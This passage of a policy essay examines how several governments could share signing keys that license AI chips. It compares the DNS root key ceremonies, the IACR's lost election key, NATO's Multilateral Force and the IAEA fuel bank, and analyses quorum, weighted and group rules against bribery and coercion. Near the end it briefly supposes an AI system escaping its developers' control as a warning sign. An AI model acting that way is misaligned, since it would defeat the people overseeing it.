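PTI and ICANN control the rules regardless of who attends the ceremonies. A committee of their representatives can amend the practice statement, and it alone decides which amendments are significant enough to announce in advance. PTI's staff also call the ceremonies and write the scripts. The officers can refuse to take part in a ceremony that looks wrong, but they cannot call one themselves.

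The officers also do not decide what is in the root zone. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's top-level domains. ICANN refused, saying that it had to remain neutral. The officers, who are volunteers, had no power to grant the request and did not need to be consulted.

When the pandemic kept officers from travelling in April 2020, several mailed their box keys to PTI, whose staff opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. PTI held back the later ones until they were due, so for six months it needed no further help from the officers. In February 2020, a locksmith had drilled into a safe at one site after its lock failed. PTI could presumably open the deposit boxes in the same way, so the officers' consent is a weaker barrier than a threshold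 signature, which no one can bypass by breaking a lock.

The US government had considered an arrangement closer to a shared chip key. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of several options it published in 2008, would have given two or more organisations each a share of the root key itself. The government instead chose a single operator with outside participants.

In October 2026 PTI changed the root key for only the second time. ICANN explains that new hardware required a new key. PTI published the new key in January 2025 to give resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, time to add it. More than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had added it before the switch on 11 October. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). PTI will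 revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

The owner of a resolver that misses such a change can repair it in minutes, but nobody can replace a public key stored in a chip's permanent memory. Even with updatable chips, a 95% success rate would leave 50,000 of every million without valid licences until someone fixed them.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its leaders with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. In 2025 three trustees each held part of the decryption key. The association required all three to take part in counting the votes so that no two could read individual ballots or learn the result without the third.

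Voting for seven IACR posts closed on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption key, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his, and nobody could recover the result without it. Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, quotes the association's explanation that this was "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The IACR cancelled the election and started another on 21 November, this time requiring two of three trustees to decrypt the result. Yung resigned as a trustee.

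The new rule lets two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. A reader commenting on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) suggested requiring three of five trustees instead. The next table compares the rules if each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, which is a rough guess. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) notes that the IACR has used Helios every year since 2010, and one lost key in sixteen elections with three trustees each would be a rate of about 2%.

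| Rule | Chance that lost keys prevent a count | Trustees who must collude to read ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 3 |

Two more trustees would therefore have reduced the risk of loss without making collusion any easier. The extra two would have helped less if all five had the same loyalties. The three trustees formed the election committee, which the board appoints from its own members under IACR's *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research* (2025). Yung's replacement, Michel Abdalla, was the association's president, according to minutes from IACR (2025). Any of these thresholds would have done little to reassure a voter who distrusted the board.

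The association lost only about a month because its members could vote again. Holders of a chip key might not have a similar remedy. If all seven holders had to sign every ruleset and one lost its key, the other six could not approve the update needed to replace that holder. Aarne and Petrie's extension rule would keep the chips running, but nobody could change the rules again.

### A nuclear fleet with mixed crews

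In the early 1960s the United States proposed that NATO members jointly own a fleet of nuclear-armed ships called the Multilateral Force. By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships with eight Polaris missiles each. The main purpose was to give West Germany a part in nuclear defence so that it would not want nuclear weapons of its own.

Each ship would have a crew from at least three countries, so that no single government could easily seize it. The US Navy tried this on a destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*, which had a crew from seven NATO countries in 1964 and 1965. The trial went well enough to suggest that mixed crews were practical. For chip keys, a signing site with staff from rival states might also be hard to seize, but the staff's nationalities would not determine whose consent a signature required.

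NATO members never settled that question for the missiles. The United States insisted on a veto over firing them, but some German and Italian officials hoped majority control would eventually replace it. The veto meant the allies would pay for a force that could not act without the United States, which already had many more missiles. Removing it would let other governments start a nuclear war with American weapons against American wishes. US law also did not allow the government to hand over control of nuclear weapons, and Congress was unlikely to change the law.

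France opposed the fleet, and Britain offered an alternative that kept its own submarines under a British veto. The Soviet Union objected to any German share in nuclear weapons, which made the fleet an obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964, and the plan was abandoned within two years. NATO instead created the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies could discuss nuclear policy but had no vote on using American weapons.

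The fleet never existed, so it provides no evidence about how its members would have voted. But it shows how hard it is to bargain over such a force when one member supplies the essential technology. The United States would be in a similar position in a chip agreement, because its firms design most of the chips. It might accept other key holders only if it kept a veto, and they might then see little reason to join. Chip rules would be easier to share, though, in that a bad ruleset can usually be reversed and governments would have more than a few minutes to decide on it.

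### Uranium on agreed conditions

The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan replaces most political votes with conditions that its members agreed in advance. Many countries buy enriched uranium for power stations from a handful of suppliers. If a supplier might cut them off over an unrelated dispute, they have a reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, therefore keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in reserve, about enough to fill one large reactor. Its board approved the plan in 2010, and the stock was complete by the end of 2019.

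A country can buy from the reserve if it meets three main conditions:

- Its supply has been disrupted, and it cannot get fuel from the market, another government or any other source.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and no question about its safeguards is before the board.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which opens all its nuclear material to inspection.

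The IAEA's director general decides whether the country qualifies and can then release the fuel without another board vote. The country pays the market price in advance, so the agency can restock.

The conditions leave some room for politics. The board could open a safeguards question about a country it disliked, and someone has to judge whether the country has tried every other source. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the fuel would also have to cross a neighbour's territory. The agency signed transit agreements with both Russia and China so that it would not depend on just one. No country is known to have drawn on the reserve, so nobody has seen whether the conditions would hold in a serious dispute.

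### Could conditions replace discretion over chip licences?

Holders of a chip key could agree to similar conditions for renewing licences. For example, a data centre might qualify if an inspection in the past 90 days confirmed how many chips it has, and if those chips attest that they are running the current ruleset. Each holder's signing device could check the inspection report and the attestations, then sign automatically. A holder that wanted to refuse would have to switch off or tamper with its device, which would be harder to excuse than asking for more time.

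This would move much of the power to the inspectors. A state that wanted to stop a rival's chips could press the inspectors to find a problem, or delay their visas until the last report expired. The holders could agree that a late inspection does not stop a renewal unless the owner caused the delay. They could also agree that an accusation suspends a licence only if five of the seven holders confirm it within 30 days. Both rules would give an actual violator more time.

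Signing licences in advance, as PTI did with its signatures in 2020, would remove the need for later consent. It would not work with Petrie's circuit, because each licence must include a random number that the chip has just generated. A chip that accepted dated licences could use ones signed in advance, but it would need a clock that its owner could not alter. Whoever stored the licences could also release them early or withhold them.

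Conditions work well for questions the holders can foresee and measure, such as whether a chip is in its declared location. They are much less suited to rulesets, because nobody can list in advance every dangerous thing future AI systems might do. The holders would therefore still need discretion to write new rules, even if renewals under the existing rules were automatic.

Mistakes with chip licences would also do more harm than mistakes at the fuel bank. A wrongful release from the bank gives an inspected country one load of reactor fuel, which it would have to enrich much further for a weapon, whereas a wrongly renewed licence could permit a dangerous training run. A wrongful refusal would also be worse, because a chip with a one-week licence would stop within days, while reactors usually go a year or more between refuellings, which leaves time to argue.

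### The four cases compared

The table describes the Multilateral Force as the United States proposed it.

| | Internet root key | IACR election | Multilateral Force | Fuel bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the holders | The operator, PTI | The association's board, from its own members | Each member government | The IAEA's board appoints the director general, with its members' approval |
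| Who can block | PTI, or ten of the 14 officers if five are from each site | Any one trustee in November 2025, any two since | The United States | The director general, and in practice Kazakhstan |
| What happens if one is absent | Other officers take part | The count failed under the old rule, but can go ahead under the new one | A missing American decision would prevent a launch | A deputy can act for the director general |
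| What a holder gains by defecting | Very little | Knowledge of votes, or influence over an academic society | Possibly control of nuclear weapons | Favours from a country that wants fuel, or wants a rival refused |

The root key and the fuel bank tolerate absence most easily, and both rely on a single institution that everyone else allows to run them. The Multilateral Force had no such institution, and its members could not agree on one. States that joined a chip agreement because they distrusted one another would probably also struggle to agree on one.

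### Why the internet case shows so little about temptation

Nobody is known to have misused the root key, and PTI had scheduled its 62nd ceremony for August 2026. If every ceremony carried the same risk, 62 ceremonies without misuse would rule out only a risk above about 5% per ceremony, at 95% confidence. Applying even that limit to chip keys assumes that their holders would face similar temptations.

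Holders of AI chip keys would face much greater pressure than holders of the DNS root key. Someone with the root key could forge DNS answers, but would also have to intercept the victim's traffic to deliver them. Many resolvers do not check the signatures, and websites have separate certificates that would often expose an impostor. A government that wants to redirect its own citizens can simply order local internet companies to do it, so it has little reason to bribe three crypto officers and four members of staff.

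Victims of misuse could also escape it, because the owner of a resolver can turn off signature checking or install a different root key. Anyone who abused the current key might soon find that few people trusted it. Owners of locked chips could do neither. The root key ceremonies are therefore good evidence that volunteers from many countries can turn up on time, follow a script and keep track of their cards for years, but almost no evidence of what those volunteers would do if a signature could cripple a rival's AI industry.

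## Which quorum sizes and membership rules hold up

None of the institutions just described has faced the temptations that a chip key would create, so their records can't show which signing rule to choose. But we can work out what each rule would let particular blocs do, and roughly how much a buyer or coercer would have to spend to defeat it.

### Seven rules for the same seven keys

Three of the rules compared here depend only on the number of signatures: four of seven (a simple majority), five of seven, and all seven. The other four also depend on who signs.

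- Great-power vetoes: any five holders can sign, as long as the United States and China are both among them.
- Weighted votes: the United States and China have four votes each, the United Kingdom, Japan, the Netherlands and India have two each, and Brazil has one. A signature takes 12 of the 17 votes.
- Two of three groups: the four allies form one group, China is another, and India and Brazil form a third. Two groups must consent. The allies consent if three of them sign, and India and Brazil consent if both sign.
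- Three of four groups: India and Brazil count as separate groups, and three groups must consent.

The costs in the table use the invented figures from the sections on bribery and coercion. A buyer offers each holder $101 million if that holder's choice is decisive and $1 million otherwise, and recruits the fewest holders it can while keeping the total bribe low. The United States can already frighten the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands into signing, and the last column shows how much more its threats against other holders would have to be worth.

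| Rule | Fewest who can sign | Fewest who can block | What the four allies can do alone | Bribes for a harmful ruleset ($ million) | Bribes to block a good one ($ million) | Extra threats for a harmful ruleset ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 4 | 4 | Sign and block | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Five of seven | 5 | 3 | Block | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| All seven | 7 | 1 | Block | 707 | 2 | 460 |
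| Great-power vetoes | 5 | 1 | Block | 206 | 2 | 440 |
| Weighted votes | 4 | 2 | Block | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Two of three groups | 3 | 2 | Neither | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Three of four groups | 3 | 2 | Neither | 6 | 3 | 20 |

Under a simple majority rule, the allies control the keys without any partner. If the rule requires five signatures, they need one partner, and Brazil is the easiest to coerce. With weighted votes, the allies have ten, and Brazil's one would not be enough, so they have to win over India or China.

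A quorum can act over the objections of the remaining holders. Under a five-of-seven rule, any five holders can overrule the other two. Great-power vetoes protect the United States and China from this, but not the other five holders. Under the weighted rule, China and Brazil together have only five votes, so the remaining states can overrule them. Of the rules in the table, only the group rules let the other holders overrule all four allies at once.

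Only vetoes make it expensive to buy approval for a harmful ruleset, but they also make it very cheap to pay someone to block a good one. The group rules don't protect against pivotal bribes, so a system that used them would still need secret signatures or a similar defence.

Vetoes also help a chipmaker that wants to prevent a new restriction. If the United States has a veto, the chipmaker only needs to capture the American regulator. Under the group rules, a firm that influenced only the four allied governments could not block anything, but it could if it also won over India.

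### Listing who might fail together

A threshold treats every set of four holders alike, so one that guards against the four allies failing together must also guard against the United States, China, India and Brazil failing together, which is much less likely. Designers can instead list the sets of holders they think could plausibly fail together and choose a rule that withstands the failure of any one of those sets.

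Cryptographers use the term "adversary structure" for a list of the groups of key holders whose collusion or capture a quorum rule should withstand. If a group is on the list, so is every smaller group within it, since a rule that withstands four dishonest allies should also withstand two of them. Malkhi and Reiter call their version a fail-prone system. They suggest that computers in one place, or under one administrator, might be captured together, and that those with identical hardware and software might be broken into together.

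A rule can prevent every listed set from misusing or blocking the system if and only if no two of the sets together include all the holders. If the four allies refuse to sign, the remaining holders, China, India and Brazil, must be able to form a quorum without them. Likewise, the holders outside any other listed set must be able to form a quorum. If those holders all belong to another listed set, that set can sign alone.

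Preventing holders from signing two conflicting rulesets is harder. Suppose two quorums each consist of everyone outside a different listed set. They share only the holders who are in neither set. If those holders all belong to a third listed set, they can sign both rulesets. Malkhi and Reiter show that a system can prevent this only if no three listed sets together include every holder.

The same conditions appear in research on joint computation by parties who distrust one another. Hirt and Maurer (2000), in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, consider a list of the sets of participants who might be corrupt together. They found that if corrupt participants only pool what they learn, perfectly secure computation is possible when no two sets on the list cover all the participants. If corrupt participants may also break the rules, no three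 sets may cover everyone. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* calls lists that meet these conditions Q² and Q³, respectively.

In the seven-key system, suppose the list has three groups: the four allies, China, and India with Brazil. No two of these groups include all seven holders, so requiring two of the three to sign stops any one group from signing or blocking alone. No fixed number of required signatures can do this when one group holds four of the seven keys. But the three groups together include every holder, so China could still split the system by signing one ruleset with the allies and a conflicting one with India and Brazil.

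If India and Brazil are unlikely to fail together, the list has four groups, and no three of them cover everyone. Requiring three of the four then prevents any one group from causing misuse, blocking or splitting, because any two quorums share at least two groups. A rule that only counts keys would need thirteen keys to give the same protection against a bloc of four.

The chip can check one ordinary signature without storing any information about the groups. Hirt and Maurer build their protocols by replacing one participant with several, who jointly carry out that participant's part. The key holders could similarly divide the key among the four groups so that any three groups can sign, then divide the allies' share again so that any three allies can use it. Hirt and Maurer prove that for some lists of who might collude, every secure protocol becomes impractically long as the number of participants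 grows, but seven holders have only 128 possible subsets, so this should not be a problem here.

### The political price of group consent

Under either group rule, China, India and Brazil can overrule the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands, even though US firms design most of the chips. Changing the details of the rule can't avoid this, because any rule that stops the four allies from blocking a signature must let the other three holders sign without them.

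The United States would probably object, partly because China, India and Brazil might collude. All three belong to BRICS, a group of states that often opposes Western policies. India and China have a serious border dispute, so they may be unlikely to conspire over chips. But if designers think China could persuade, pay or coerce the other two, they have to add the three as a group to the list of possible colluders. That group and the allies together include all seven holders, so under any rule at least one of the two groups could misuse or block the system.

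Designers would have to choose which failure to accept. Under a five-of-seven quorum, neither side can sign alone, but each can block the other. That is a reasonable choice if the chips keep working under the old rules during a deadlock, but a much worse one if they stop.

Technical ties could defeat a group rule in the same way. If China, India and Brazil bought signing devices from one manufacturer, a flaw in those devices could make all three fail, and the list would again contain two sets that together include every holder. Using a different device in at least one of the three countries would fix this. Whenever a holder changes its supplier, designers can check again that each pair of listed sets leaves out at least one holder.

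Malkhi and Reiter also point out that a list of the failures a system can withstand reveals which ones it cannot, and could guide an attacker. They describe a way to hide the list from a computer network's users, but governments could hardly agree to a signing rule without seeing the list. It would also be awkward to negotiate, since it would show which states the others considered puppets.

### When a vote is worth nothing

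A state's share of weighted votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In the weighted example above, Brazil has one vote but can never affect the result. Its vote would matter only if the other holders' votes in favour totalled 11, which is impossible because each of them has an even number of votes. States may still prefer to negotiate over weighted votes, which look more precise than group labels.

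The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had the same problem. When its Council of Ministers began in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Many decisions required 12 of the 17 votes, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome of those decisions.

Lionel Penrose published a way to measure this kind of influence in 1946, and John Banzhaf independently developed a similar one in 1965. The method considers every way the other members could vote, treats each as equally likely, and counts how often the remaining member would decide the outcome. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) lists Belgium as decisive in 6 of the 32 cases, France in 10 and Luxembourg in none. Banzhaf's index rescales these counts to add up to 1, which is useful for comparing members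 under one rule but misleading for comparing different rules.

Luxembourg did have some power. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains that 12 votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. Otherwise, four of the six states also had to agree. If France, West Germany and Italy voted in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands voted against, Luxembourg could be the fourth.

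Alliances also change how often each member is decisive. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had settled each question by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together, Luxembourg would have been decisive as often as Belgium. In the weighted chip example, China is decisive in 11 of 32 cases and India in 5 when everyone votes independently. If the four allies always vote together, China and India are equally powerful despite China's two extra votes, because the bloc needs only one of them to reach 12 votes, and either will do.

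The Penrose measure also gives a rough price for a single vote. Felsenthal and Machover imagine someone who stands to gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and who knows the voting rule but nothing about the members' views. That person should pay at most £1 million multiplied by a member's voting power for that member's vote. With $1 billion at stake, a vote would be worth about $310 million to a briber under a four-of-seven rule, $230 million under five of seven and $16 million under unanimity. The vote of a holder in Luxembourg's position would be worth nothing.

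The low price under unanimity depends on assuming that the other holders vote at random and so almost never all agree. If six holders have already signed, the seventh's refusal is worth the whole $1 billion. The measure is therefore better for finding badly chosen weights than for predicting the size of a bribe. It is also worth recalculating whenever the membership changes. Felsenthal and Machover found that Luxembourg's power increased when new members joined in 1973, 1981 and 1995, mostly because of mistakes in allocating the votes.

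### Two tests in Brussels and a veto in Washington

According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, the EU now requires votes in favour from at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The state threshold stops a few large states from passing a law alone, and the population threshold stops many small ones from doing so. For most proposals that do not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the state threshold rises to 72%, or 20 states, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

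A blocking minority in the EU Council must include at least four states. If only three vote against a proposal, it passes even if the others represent less than 65% of the EU's population. Without that rule, Germany, France and Italy could block proposals together, since they have well over 35% of the population.

A population test for the seven chip keys would let either India or China block a decision alone, because each has about two-fifths of the seven states' combined population. Weighting the states by computing power instead would favour the United States. A clause like the EU's could remove these vetoes. For example, the chips could accept any five signatures, even if the signers failed the population or computing test.

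The most important decisions at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) require 85% of the votes, and each member's share of the votes depends largely on how much it contributes. The United States has about 16.5%, enough to veto those decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* gives 17.43%, which appears to be the American share of contributions. The IMF approves loans and many other policies by simple majority, so the United States can't block those alone.

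The veto also gives power to Congress, which must approve American consent to some changes. The IMF (2023) reported that governors with 92.86% of the votes had approved a 50% increase in members' contributions. In April 2026 the Fund was still hoping for approval from Congress, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). Congress had held up an earlier reform for more than five years, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. A chip approver whose parliament had to ratify each new ruleset could cause similar delays even if its government wanted to sign.

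A state may also gain a veto that the written rules don't give it. In 1965 France boycotted the EEC's Council, partly to prevent wider use of majority voting. The other members agreed in January 1966 to keep negotiating when a state's vital interests were at stake. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) note that this gave every member a veto until the mid-1980s. The Council adopted 40 legislative proposals by qualified majority in 1986, three times as many as in 1985.

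A boycott would not affect a chip, which accepts a valid signature no matter who is absent from the meeting. But the other key holders might promise never to sign against an important state's wishes, to keep it in the agreement. A five-of-seven rule could then give that state the equivalent of a great-power veto.

### A different threshold for each act

The IMF's example suggests that designers should vary the threshold by type of decision, since a mistaken licence affects one owner while a bad ruleset can affect every chip.

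The threshold for issuing licences should be low if the main concern is that holders will shut down honest owners. If any two of the seven holders can issue a licence, an owner's chips shut down only when at least six refuse. No state can license its own violator without a partner, though the United States would find a partner more easily than China would. Requiring the two signatures to come from different groups would reduce that advantage. But because the four allies count as one group, China, India and Brazil could then shut down American chips by refusing together.

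The holders could have a separate power to suspend a licence before it expires. That power should need more signatures, perhaps five, because the owner may have done nothing wrong and a short licence will expire soon anyway.

A new ruleset should need broader support than an extension of the existing rules, because an extension gives nobody new powers, though a low threshold also makes secret extensions easier. Requiring three of four groups would be better if designers mainly feared the alliance and trusted China, India and Brazil to remain independent of one another. If they feared two opposing blocs, five of seven would be safer, provided that a smaller number could extend the existing rules.

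Changing the quorum should require at least as many signatures as any act the quorum controls. Suppose all seven holders must sign new rules, but any five can change the membership or the threshold. Those five could lower the threshold for new rules to five, which would remove the other two holders' vetoes, and then write whatever rules they liked.

Designers could also apply Dalrymple's idea of irreversible limits to the quorum, by making chips permanently reject any update that lowers the threshold for approving new rules. This would help if a single state started the system and promised to share control later, because it could not take back sole control after admitting others. The limit would not force the state to admit them, however, so until then its promise would have only political backing.

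A very high threshold for membership changes creates a problem when a holder loses its key, as the cryptographers' association discovered. One solution is to treat replacing a state's key differently from replacing the state. Five holders could approve a new key for the same government, to take effect after 90 days unless someone used the old key to object. A state that still had its key could then stop the others from expelling it under the pretext of replacing a lost key. But a thief with the old key could also object, so the holders would need another procedure for stolen keys.

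### Caps, rotation, lotteries and observers

A cap on each alliance's keys is simpler than a group rule. With seven keys and a threshold of five, the cap would have to be two to prevent an alliance from signing or blocking on its own. Two of the four allies would therefore lose their keys to more independent states.

It is harder to define an alliance than to cap the number of key holders from it. A cap on NATO members would count the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, but not Japan. The cap would also have to change if alliances changed. A state might even delay a formal alliance to keep its key, while cooperating closely in private.

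Alternatively, all four allies could keep their keys, but the chip could count at most two of their signatures towards a threshold of three. The allies would then need one other holder to sign, while China, India and Brazil could sign without them. Blocking a ruleset would be harder than under the group rules, because at least three holders would have to refuse. But two allies and Brazil could sign a harmful ruleset, so a quorum would be easier to bribe or coerce.

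Rotating the keys gives more states a turn and makes lasting capture harder, but it doesn't necessarily make bribery harder. American aid rose when countries joined the UN Security Council and fell after they left, which suggests that buyers pay whoever holds the seat. A government about to give up its key may also be more willing to sell a final signature, since it has no future influence to protect.

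Rotation can also leave former holders able to sign. Current holders can transfer a shared key to new members without changing the public key stored in the chips, but if former members keep copies of their old shares, any five who served in the same period still have a working quorum. If all seven holders are replaced every two years, then after ten years five past groups might each be able to sign. Designers can avoid this by giving each new group a different public key and making the chips reject the old one, but every chip must then receive the update.

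Drawing holders by lot would make it harder for a buyer to know whom to pay. Suppose a lottery selects seven states from a pool of 30, and ten of the 30 belong to a bloc. The chance that at least five members of the bloc hold keys is about 2.6%. With a new draw every month, that would happen about once every three years on average. In 43% of draws, the bloc would have at least three members holding keys, enough to prevent a quorum.

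A larger draw would protect better. If the lottery picked fifteen states and eleven had to sign, the bloc of ten could never sign alone. But a major state is unlikely to accept any lottery that might leave it without a key. In the draw of seven, the United States would get no key 77% of the time. Random selection would be more acceptable for choosing which inspectors visit a data centre, or which of several officials uses a state's key on a given day.

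Observer seats let states without keys read proposed rules, inspect the records and publicise abuses. Observers have no signature to sell, so a buyer has less reason to bribe them, though it might still pay them to stay quiet. But they can't stop a quorum that ignores them. A state whose vote can never change the result, like Luxembourg's under the 12-vote rule, can't stop one either, and offering it observer status instead would at least make its lack of power clear.

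### Binding the leading AI state

The hardest choice among these rules is whether a supermajority should be able to overrule the state with the most advanced AI. If that state has a veto, it can block any limit on its own lead, and the other holders share control only in name, even though its AI may be the one that worries them most.

Aarne and Petrie also see a danger in leaving the other states without a say. A militarily powerful state that is falling behind in AI might attack while it still has an advantage, and a lasting say in the rules could make an attack seem less necessary. They think leading states would much prefer to promise instead that their AI will not threaten other states' security, because they could then keep most of their lead. That promise would be hard to verify, and the other states would lose bargaining power as the lead grew.

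But the same supermajority could write rules that hurt only the leader, which is the main argument for vetoes. For example, if the holders capped training runs just above the size the second-largest developer needs, the cap would formally apply to everyone but restrict only the largest developer.

The leading state may also refuse to join. In the main example of Aarne and Petrie's model, a state with an 80% chance of winning the AI race expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, from racing and only 1 from the agreement, so it stays out. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the other states could offer it concessions. Raising the agreement's value to 1.1 would be enough here.

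A rule that lets the others outvote the leader makes racing more attractive to it. If the leader's fear of harmful rules reduced the value of the agreement from 1 to 0.8, it would do better by racing once its chance of winning passed 59%, instead of 74%. But if governments thought the risk of catastrophe was 40%, even a state certain to win would expect only 0.9 from racing, so it should accept a cut of at most 10% in the agreement's value.

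A supermajority is therefore easier to justify when the leading state sees a serious danger. That state might agree in advance that five of seven keyholders could impose a temporary limit after specified warning signs, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control. It would keep its veto over permanent rules. The temporary limit should expire after a fixed period, and the same five should not be able to renew it indefinitely. The leading state would still have to trust the others not to invent an emergency.

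### States that can make their own chips

All these rules bind a state only as long as it needs the chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its own could gradually leave the agreement by producing them without guarantee processors. They think this would at least give the others time to react. They also point out that no state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. States could deliberately keep production divided so that none could leave easily.

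The cost of leaving limits what a majority can demand. Suppose a ruleset costs China $30 billion a year, and building an independent supply of equivalent chips would cost $300 billion. Ignoring interest and running costs, leaving would take ten years to pay off, and the rules might change before then. If China's existing industry reduced the cost to $60 billion, leaving would pay off in two years. China might then have an effective veto over costly rules, even if the other six holders could legally outvote it.

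This limit may tighten before shared control is ready. Ansari warns that the most important hardware controls could take about as long to develop and deploy as chip production stays concentrated enough for them to work.

The state that hosts the main chip designers could also escape the quorum by ordering them to put different public keys in the next generation of chips. The old quorum would still control the old chips, but those chips would matter less as new ones replaced them. To prevent this, the other holders would need factory inspections like those described earlier, or an essential part that only they could supply.
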